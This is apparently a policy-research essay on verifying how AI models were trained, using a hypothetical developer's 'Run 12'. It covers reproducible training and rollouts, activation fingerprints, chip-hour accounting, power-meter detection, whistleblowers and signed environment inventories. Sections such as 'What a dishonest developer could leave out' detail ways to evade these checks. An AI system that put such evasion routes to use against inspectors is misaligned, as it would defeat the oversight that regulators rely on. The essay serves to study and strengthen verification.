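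These differences soon spread through a training run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes short test runs with the same starting model, settings and random seed. Their losses matched for the first two updates and differed at the third.

An inspector can allow for such differences with a tolerance, but an exact match is stronger evidence because nobody has to judge whether a discrepancy is innocent. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of computation that allow an exact match. A *deterministic* computation gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, and a *reproducible* one also gives that result on different kinds of hardware.

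Xia and colleagues used deterministic training and repeated 2,100 updates of models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. Every repeated update matched bit for bit. For the 7-billion-parameter model, deterministic calculation and record-keeping added 13% to 50% to the training time, depending on text length. The auditor needed the same type of GPU and the same software as the developer.

Donaghy and colleagues made the entire pretraining run of a 1.6-billion-parameter model reproducible. Their software fixes the order of every sum and the sequence of the training data, so an auditor can repeat one update of a 48-GPU run on a single consumer GPU or even an ordinary processor. Training was about five times slower than with well-optimized conventional software, and nearly seven times slower with a digest of the model's state at every update.

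*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) compares such work to reproducible software builds and concludes that exactly reproducing large models is a tractable engineering problem. Outsiders can sometimes rebuild an old software package even if its makers never planned for it. But *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) explains that developers generally can't guarantee exact replay of training afterwards unless they planned for it and saved the right checkpoints. A regulator would therefore have to require repeatable training before Run 12 began.

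### What reinforcement learning adds

All of these exact repeats used fixed training data. Donaghy and colleagues' sequence of texts depends only on a random seed and a list of files, so any auditor can reconstruct it. Run 12's training data doesn't exist until the model attempts the tasks, and it depends on the current weights, the environments and the random choice of every token. To repeat an update from the beginning, the inspector would need these records as well as the usual training state:

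| Record | Why the inspector needs it |
|---|---|
| Rollouts, including discarded ones | To see what the model learned from and how Radia selected it |
| The version of the weights behind each part of a rollout | The weights may change while an attempt is under way |
| Random seeds | To repeat the model's choice of each token |
| The environment's starting state and any replies from outside services | To give the model the same situation |
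| Grader outputs | The rewards determine which behavior the update reinforces |

In the simplest check, the inspector repeats only the update, using the saved rollouts and rewards as fixed data. If the result matches, the inspector knows that training on those rollouts leads from one checkpoint to the next. But Radia could have produced the rollouts in an unlisted environment, so the inspector also has to check that the stated version of the model generated them and that the listed environment supplied the replies and rewards.

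### Repeating the model's attempts

The software that generates rollouts processes requests in batches to save time, and it may use a different calculation method depending on the batch size. The same prompt can therefore get a different answer when the system is busier. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a standard system, and its final answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

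Xin and colleagues' system holds constant the choices that would otherwise vary with the load. With the random seeds recorded, it reproduced all 512 test rollouts bit for bit on each of three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. It generated text 8% to 16% more slowly than the standard system. It guarantees exact repetition only with the same model, settings and arrangement of hardware, and Xin and colleagues haven't yet applied it to training agents.

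*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents a method that removes one of these restrictions by giving identical results when a model is split across a different number of GPUs. This would help an inspector whose cluster is smaller than the developer's.

Some teams have made whole reinforcement-learning runs repeatable. According to SGLang (2025), a project that develops software for running language models, the training framework slime made the training of an 8-billion-parameter model fully reproducible. slime's *Reproducibility* page lists the required settings and gives an example with a much smaller model that solves mathematics problems.

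| Work | What the researchers repeated | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Fine-tuning updates on fixed data | All 2,100 identical on matching hardware | 13–50% more training time for a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Pretraining updates on fixed data | Repeatable on different kinds of hardware | Training about five times slower |
| Xin and colleagues | Rollouts on mathematics problems | 512 of 512 identical for each of three models, on the same setup | Generation 8–16% slower |
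| SGLang | A reinforcement-learning run | Reported as fully reproducible | About 34% for generation, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* |

Repeatable generation seems to be getting faster. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports a slowdown of about 61.5% in an early version from September 2025. But developers may still decide against it. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) fixed its random seeds but did not enforce strict determinism in its reinforcement-learning runs, because training was expected to take three to five times as long.

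Developers also have their own reason to adopt some of these methods. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the mismatch in token probabilities between training and text-generation software, which Senghaas and colleagues also observed, can ruin a training run by itself. In one experiment, the average reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 with a standard system but reached 0.753 when the two programs agreed exactly. An honest developer might therefore use exact calculation anyway, despite the overhead, and an inspector could take advantage of that.

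An inspector who can't repeat the rollouts exactly can instead compare fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, which takes less computation. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model using rollouts from volunteers' untrusted computers. Each computer recorded a compact fingerprint every 32 tokens. A trusted machine then ran the finished text through the stated version of the model and compared the fingerprints, with some allowance for differences between GPUs.

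Recording the fingerprints slowed generation by only about 1%. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating, because a model can process a finished text all at once but has to write a new one token by token. The method worked in a real training run, which is encouraging. However, Prime Intellect ran the trainer itself and used the fingerprints to check volunteers it didn't trust, while the company running the trainer is the party an inspector of Run 12 would distrust. The fingerprints also don't show which environment produced the replies in a rollout, and the volunteers' reported rewards only had to fall within set limits.

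### Repeating the environment's side

To check the environment, the inspector could start a sandbox from the listed image, run the commands recorded in a rollout and compare the outputs with the recorded ones. The inspector could then run the listed grader on the finished work and compare the reward with the recorded one. Liu's system does much the same for two simple control tasks.

Combining these checks could reveal that Radia listed an X-ray task but ran software repair in its sandboxes, a substitution that a trusted execution environment around the trainer would miss. If Radia kept the real rollouts, running the recorded commands in the X-ray environment would produce very different replies. If it wrote false rollouts to match the listed task, training on them should not produce the logged checkpoint. The checks are therefore much stronger together than separately.

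Replaying commands takes fairly little compute because most sandboxes don't need a GPU and the inspector doesn't need to run the model. Replay is also easier because attempts are normally separate. LMSYS's *Miles v0.1* (2026), for example, describes a training system that gives each multi-turn attempt its own isolated environment. For a 200-turn task, Radia could save a snapshot every 20 turns so that the inspector could check one stretch without replaying the rest.

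Exact matches will be less common than they are for the model's arithmetic. A program may print the time, use its own random numbers or finish tasks in a different order on a busy machine. The inspector would need rules about which differences to ignore, and Radia could reduce the number of differences by fixing the sandbox's clock and random seeds. If the environment uses live web search, the inspector can supply the saved replies but can't confirm that the web pages contained that text.

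A grader that runs fixed tests is usually easy to rerun. Reproducing a grading model's scores exactly requires the same care as reproducing the rollouts, so an inspector might instead check that the new scores are close to the recorded ones and examine any large differences.

The inspector would also want evidence that the rollouts existed at the time of the run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes and timestamps all traffic into and out of a data center, so that a developer can later match its declared work to the traffic. A similar device between Radia's sandboxes and its trainer could record digests of the rollouts as they passed.

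### Randomized data order and online learning

A developer who can choose the training data and its order has more freedom to construct a training record that ends in weights it already has. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend that the starting weights and the order of the data be verifiably random. If the dataset is fixed, the inspector could provide a random seed for its order after the developer has committed to its contents.

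Baker and colleagues note in their Appendix A.4 that this safeguard is incompatible with online learning, where the model generates data as it trains. Radia can't shuffle Run 12's rollouts across the whole run, because the rollouts for update 351 depend on the weights produced by update 350. Baker and colleagues suggest checking instead that the developer didn't generate the data in a way that would help it construct a false record.

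Appendix A.5 lists methods that might help with such a check. The inspector could look for unusual statistical patterns in the data, ask an AI model to look for anything suspicious in it, or require the developer to produce the program that generated it. In Run 12, that program consists mainly of the model, the environments and the graders. The environment inventory would therefore help the inspector trace where each rollout came from, and it would also be one of the records being checked.

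The training code needs checking too. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring it to have the recognizable structure of gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks:

new weights = old weights + u(gradients so far)

A gradient indicates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and u is a simple rule for turning gradients into an update. The inspector would supply the software that connects the parts of the calculation and would run each part separately. The inspector could also compute some gradients with independent code, to help catch training code that discards its own results and loads weights from somewhere else. The structure also fits Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), so this safeguard can also work for reinforcement learning.

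The inspector may also be able to recover some of the benefit of random order. After Radia has logged its list of environments, the inspector could supply the seeds that select the tasks and the model's tokens. Jaghouar and colleagues used a seed to select tasks so that volunteers couldn't choose easy ones. If Radia sorted its tasks into groups by difficulty during training, as the INTELLECT-3 team did, the seed could still select tasks within each group. We know of no experiment on how well this would replace a random order for the whole dataset.

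### Who may see the code and weights

Repeating an update requires the model's weights and training code, which may be a company's most valuable secrets. Xia and colleagues' auditor sees the checkpoints and the training data. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) acknowledges that its method works for closed models only if the developer trusts the auditor with the weights. *Verde* (2025) has several parties run the same training job and a referee settle disagreements. This works if at least one party is honest, but more parties need access to the job.

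Radia could limit what each inspector sees. Someone who replays recorded commands needs the environments and rollouts but not the weights. That inspector would still see valuable tasks and possibly patients' scans, but the copy of the model could stay under tighter control.

For checks that do need the weights, Shavit proposed a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues describe small clusters that the developer and the verifier could secure together. The developer would bring its code, data and checkpoints, the cluster would repeat the selected work, and the verifier would learn the result without taking away the files. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call the necessary infrastructure "a tall order" and include mutually trusted data centers among the projects that have to start early.

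The developer worries that such a cluster will leak the weights, and the inspector worries that someone has altered it to approve false records. In *Part III* of a series on security hardware for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss how rival countries could come to trust the same equipment. The countries could review an existing design, develop a new one together or use duplicate parts. For example, each side could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different outputs. Aarne and Petrie write about processors attached to AI chips in general, but the same approach could protect a cluster used to repeat training.

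They also recommend testing finished devices at random. Inspectors who examined one device in every thousand would have about a 63% chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Random testing is useful against large-scale tampering, but a cluster for repeating Run 12 might contain only a few dozen machines, so both sides would probably want to examine each one.

To repeat rollouts exactly with Xin and colleagues' system, the cluster would also need the same kind of GPUs as Radia's, in the same arrangement. Donaghy and colleagues' approach would allow different hardware but make the original training much slower. The cluster would need sandboxes too, and it would have to use saved replies instead of the internet to keep the weights from leaking.

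The cluster used for checking could be fairly small. With a twentieth of the computing power that Radia used, it would take as long to repeat one 50-update segment as the whole of Run 12 took. Thirty single updates would take about 60% of that time. Checking the saved rollouts with fingerprints, rather than generating them again, could shorten this considerably because the cluster would process finished text instead of writing it token by token.

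## What a dishonest developer could leave out

An inspector who repeats part of Run 12 can confirm that Radia's records match the training they describe, but can't confirm that the records cover all of Radia's training. A company that wanted to hide an autonomous agent from an inspector would probably keep Run 12 free of agent training, let the inspector repeat any part of it, and train the agent somewhere the inventory doesn't cover.

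A dishonest developer could train without recording anything, describe an environment misleadingly, teach agent skills by imitation, or continue training after the last recorded checkpoint. If it controlled both the builder and the signing key, it could also forge the records.

### Training that nobody declares

Suppose Radia trains a second model on software-repair environments and tells nobody. The second half of the framework from Baker and colleagues addresses this. The inspector accounts for all the chips' time in the data centers the developer has declared, and looks for undeclared chips at known or hidden sites. Baker and colleagues focus on chips because chips are harder to hide than data or code and have fewer other uses than electricity does.

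Accounting for the chips' time means comparing the hours they were running with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. Suppose Radia has 10,000 chips and they run for 90 days, which makes 21.6 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Radia declares work totaling 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and the inspector confirms that figure by repeating samples of the work. The inspector estimates utilization at 40%, give or take four percentage points:

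| Actual utilization | Chip-hours needed for the declared work | Chip-hours left over |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 21.6 million | None |
| 40% | 19.4 million | 2.2 million |
| 44% | 17.7 million | 3.9 million |

If Run 12 used 1,000 chips for 30 days, it took 720,000 chip-hours. Radia would have had time for five more runs of that size at 44% utilization, but none at 36%. Its declaration is the same in both cases, so the inspector can't use these figures to tell which is true.

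Baker and colleagues would have the inspector assume a high utilization, so that a company can't hide chip-hours by running its chips more efficiently than it admits. But if Radia were honest and its chips ran at 36%, it then couldn't explain 18% of their time. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating what similar clusters achieve and helping honest companies reach that level. The inspector would still need to allow some margin, and even 5% would leave 1.08 million chip-hours unexplained, more than Run 12 used.

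Real estimates could easily be worse than this one. Utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. It is probably especially hard to predict for reinforcement learning, because chips may wait for sandboxes to finish running commands. The framework is also meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and Run 12 is smaller.

### Power meters and network taps

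An inspector can reduce this uncertainty by measuring what the chips are doing. In a large training run, the chips typically calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data center's power supply could detect the cycle. The inspector would own the meter, so they wouldn't have to trust the operator's hardware.

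In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data when the operator wasn't hiding anything, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of eight ways tried to disguise the cycle, the most effective hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small training experiments, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

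This is encouraging for detecting large, conventional training runs, although the power data came from a model rather than a real data center. The method is less promising for hidden agent training. Kimpson and colleagues leave out training in which the chips aren't synchronized. They also treat small training and fine-tuning jobs as normal background activity, so their method isn't designed to detect them. In reinforcement learning, many chips generate rollouts, which is the same kind of work as answering customers' questions.

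Network taps could provide more detail by copying the data that passes between chips, so that a trusted computer can compare it with the declared work. However, Baker and colleagues list that comparison as an unsolved research problem. Security features built into the chips could record even more, but the inspector would have to trust chips that the developer owns.

Scher and Thiergart consider a simpler restriction, limiting the data that flows into and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still run a model that answers text questions, but they couldn't efficiently join other groups in a large training run. A small fine-tuning job might still fit within one group.

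### Chips outside the known data centers

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers, because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow and improvements in distributed training will let many scattered sites train a model together. Inspectors could count the existing chips, monitor the factories that make new ones, and use cameras to check that chips stay where their owners declared them.

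Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, add several ways to look for undeclared sites, including satellite and infrared images, customs records, large payments and electricity use. They also describe how each could be evaded, and hope that combining methods would cover the weaknesses of any one. Most of these methods would work better for a large data center than for a few racks in an office building.

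Chips can also be hard to track. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter *Transformer*, describes congressional hearings that December about the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he hadn't known about it. If even the manufacturer can lose track of its chips, an international register would probably miss some. A developer might also rent chips in a country that hadn't joined the agreement.

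### Employees who know about a hidden run

Employees can reveal information that meters miss. Baker and colleagues point out that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a violation. An employee may also know a fact that contradicts the company's declaration, such as how many chips a team was using in March, without realizing that anything is wrong. Inspectors could learn such facts in private interviews.

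The company might try to identify or stop anyone who wanted to talk. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring it to regularly send various employees to a building secured by the inspectors, so that a visit wouldn't mark anyone as a whistleblower. Rewards can also encourage whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle in 2016, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

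Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues say this is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues' caution seems right for agent training. Building thousands of environments by hand would involve many potential witnesses, but DeepSeek already uses AI agents to build environments, so a small, loyal team might now be enough. If a company bought its environments from a startup, the startup would at least know about the sale.

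### An accurate digest with a misleading description

A misleading description can be literally true. In environment 1,204, the test archive of earlier scans could be an elaborate computer system that the model had to explore and repair before it could find anything. An inspector who opened the entry might see X-rays and not investigate further.

Inspectors should judge each environment by its files and use the description only as a guide. They can read the turn and time limits, tools and network permissions directly from the environment. They can also read a sample of rollouts to see what the model did to earn its reward. An AI model could examine all 2,000 environments and flag any that don't seem to match their descriptions, although a dishonest developer might write the files to mislead it.

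Even a careful reviewer may find some cases hard to judge. A good X-ray assistant might need to search an archive or recover from a failed command, and these skills are also useful to an autonomous agent. Thousands of short medical tasks could together teach a model a lot of general independence, even if no single task looked suspicious.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that technical rules may not fully capture the policy goals behind them, and suggest conservative thresholds that policymakers review periodically. For example, a tool-only rule could limit the number of turns in each task. Inspectors could easily check this limit, but it would allow some agents and forbid some harmless tools. Nobody appears to have measured how reliably reviewers can recognize agent training from an environment's files.

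### Agent skills learned from transcripts

A model can learn to act as an agent without attempting any tasks itself. The developer can have another model attempt the tasks, save transcripts of the successful attempts, and train its own model to imitate them. An SBOM would list the transcripts as a dataset, but an inventory limited to reinforcement-learning environments would omit them, as it would omit INTELLECT-3's fine-tuning stage.

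The simplest remedy is to make the inventory cover any dataset that contains recorded actions and their results. For each transcript, the developer would identify the model that produced it and the environment the model was working in. If the developer bought the transcripts, the seller would have to provide this information.

A dishonest developer could still mix unlabeled transcripts into a much larger dataset. If it had 100,000 transcripts of 65,536 tokens each, the maximum length of a rollout in INTELLECT-3, they would contain about 6.6 billion tokens, or 0.07% of a dataset of 10 trillion. An inspector who read 1,000 randomly chosen passages would have slightly less than an even chance of seeing part of one. Searching the whole dataset by computer would work much better if the transcripts still looked like a series of commands and replies.

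Compute accounting would help little here. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 100 billion weights would need about 4 × 10²¹ operations to learn from these transcripts once. At 40% utilization, that is about 2,700 chip-hours, or 114 chips for one day. In the earlier example, the inspector couldn't account for as many as 3.9 million chip-hours. Producing the transcripts would take more computing, but another company might have done that. Inspectors would have to rely mainly on examining the data and testing the finished model.

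### Training after the recorded checkpoint

Radia could sign an honest inventory for the last checkpoint of Run 12 and then train the model further. The inventory would still be true of that checkpoint, but Radia would be using a different model. The extra training wouldn't necessarily require much hardware. Aarne and Petrie note that breaking rules on how companies develop AI would require many compromised chips, but even a few would be enough to break rules on fine-tuning or other later training.

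An inspector can look for such changes by comparing the signed checkpoint's digest with that of the model in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a trusted execution environment could help confirm that the model a company submits for testing is the same one it trained or deployed. The comparison should include every file that affects the model's behavior, since developers can store later training in a small add-on file without changing the main weights.

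Companies often have good reasons to update a model, so the rules should require a new inventory for each update, linked to the previous checkpoint. Otherwise mismatches would be so common that inspectors would learn to ignore them.

None of this helps with a copy that the inspector never sees. Radia could sell the recorded model to hospitals and keep the retrained one for its own use. A draft US law, the SAFE AI Act, partly addresses this by requiring tests before internal use as well as before release, according to Hashim and colleagues. Someone would still have to discover the internal model. And if a developer publishes its weights, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-3, anyone can train the model further.

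### Who should operate the builder

If Radia operates the training cluster and holds the signing key, it can forge a complete set of matching records, a kind of dishonesty that SLSA leaves out of scope. The main alternatives are to have a cloud provider, an independent auditor or a government agency run the part of the cluster that writes and signs the records:

| Operator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
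|---|---|---|
| The developer | Has the expertise, and keeps its secrets in-house | Can forge any record |
| A cloud provider | Already runs the machines and keeps its own usage and billing records | Wants to keep the customer, and may belong to the same company |
| An independent auditor | Has no direct interest in the model's success | May depend on the developer for fees and access |
| A government agency | Can demand access and penalize false statements | May misuse its access, and other countries may distrust it |

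A cloud provider is a reasonable choice if it has no other ties to the developer. Its bills would also help with compute accounting, because they record how many chips the developer rented and for how long. Baker and colleagues suggest making such providers report violations that they could reasonably be expected to notice, so that a failure to report could be a sign of complicity. This wouldn't help with a company like Google, which trains its models in its own data centers.

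An auditor's independence depends largely on who chooses and pays it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they choose. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. That should bring in more outsiders, but an auditor may be reluctant to accuse the company that hired it. Two of the bills before Congress, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would also rely on independent verification organizations.

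The SAFE AI Act would go further and place government evaluators inside AI companies to test their models. It would also include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The evaluators' described role doesn't include operating training clusters or signing records, but they would be well placed to take on the signing because they would already work inside the company. The bill is still a draft, and most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

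Government control also carries risks. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Dividing the work seems better than giving all of it to one operator. Radia could keep its hardware while an auditor ran the small part of the system that writes the records. The auditor and a government evaluator would each hold a key, and a record would be valid only with both signatures, which in-toto's thresholds already allow. Under an international agreement, a foreign inspector could hold a third key. Radia would then have to deceive or corrupt several outsiders to get a false record signed, although it could still train a model on machines that none of them knew about.

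### The case for signed records

Even if signed records don't reveal cheating when Radia submits them, they commit the company to a detailed account that later evidence may contradict.

Suppose in 2028 a former employee gives an inspector a rollout from Run 12 in which the model repairs software for 200 turns. Without an inventory, Radia could say that this had always been a minor part of the project and that nobody had asked. With one, the inspector can check whether the environment is on the list Radia logged. If it isn't, and the rollout is genuine, Radia made a false statement on a known date. To avoid this, a dishonest company would have to find people willing to sign its false account, then keep that account consistent for years with its bills, emails and employees' memories.

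American defense contractors have faced penalties for such statements. LOGZONE, an Alabama company that provided logistics services to the Navy, had to assess its own compliance with a federal cybersecurity standard. According to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026), it gave itself a perfect score of 110. A government audit in 2024 found that the real score was negative. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* announced a settlement under the False Claims Act, which prohibits knowingly making false claims for government money.

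LOGZONE's score was a precise claim that the government could compare with the audit. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny*, the Justice Department holds that cybersecurity requirements affect the government's decision to pay a contractor, so knowingly making a false certification of compliance breaks the law.

Other cybersecurity cases have led to larger payments. Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay about $2 million in September 2026, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity*. An $8.4 million settlement from May 2025 began with a whistleblower's allegations (Mayer Brown, 2026), which supports the idea that records and whistleblowers work well together.

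The False Claims Act wouldn't cover an AI company that sold only to private customers, so a tool-only rule would need its own penalties. These would have to be much larger than what LOGZONE paid, which a leading AI company might regard as a minor expense. If a chip-hour cost $2, the computing for Run 12 would cost $1.44 million, nearly three times that amount. Criminal liability for the executives who sign, as under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, would probably be a stronger deterrent.

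If an executive signs a statement saying only that "Run 12 used these 2,001 environments", a secret second run doesn't make it false. The law should require the executive to state that the inventory covers all the training that contributed to the model, including imitation and later fine-tuning, and that the company has declared all its other training runs. Leaving something out on purpose would then make the statement false.

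### The danger of false confidence

Critics could cite the LOGZONE case as evidence that self-assessment is not enough. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the alleged failures lasted from May 2021 to March 2025. A perfect self-assessed score gives officials little reason to investigate, and an independent audit revealed the problem. The Defense Department's updated rules will require third-party verification for many contractors, according to Mondaq's *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms Significant Upward Trajectory*. This suggests that the department no longer considers self-assessment sufficient in many cases.

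Valid provenance could have reassured users of TanStack's malicious packages, and an environment inventory could mislead people in the same way. An official with a small staff might see 2,001 matching digests and a valid signature and conclude that Radia had trained no agents.

Adding an auditor's signature might make matters worse if the auditor had no reliable way to check the claim. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed federal framework for AI because the framework's third-party audits and other important requirements depend on methods that don't exist yet.

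False confidence would do the most harm if governments cut back on model tests, interviews or searches for undeclared chips because inventories looked clean. A dishonest developer could then hide its agent training more easily than if no inventory existed. This is a strong argument against accepting an inventory as proof of compliance, but a weaker one against requiring it. LOGZONE's score would have needed an independent audit in any case, and without the score the government would have found it harder to show that the company had made a false claim.

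Regulators could reduce the danger by fixing the number of surprise inspections in advance, so that a company couldn't lower it by submitting a clean inventory. They could also require every inspection report to begin with what the inspector couldn't verify. In Radia's case, that might be up to 3.9 million unexplained chip-hours.
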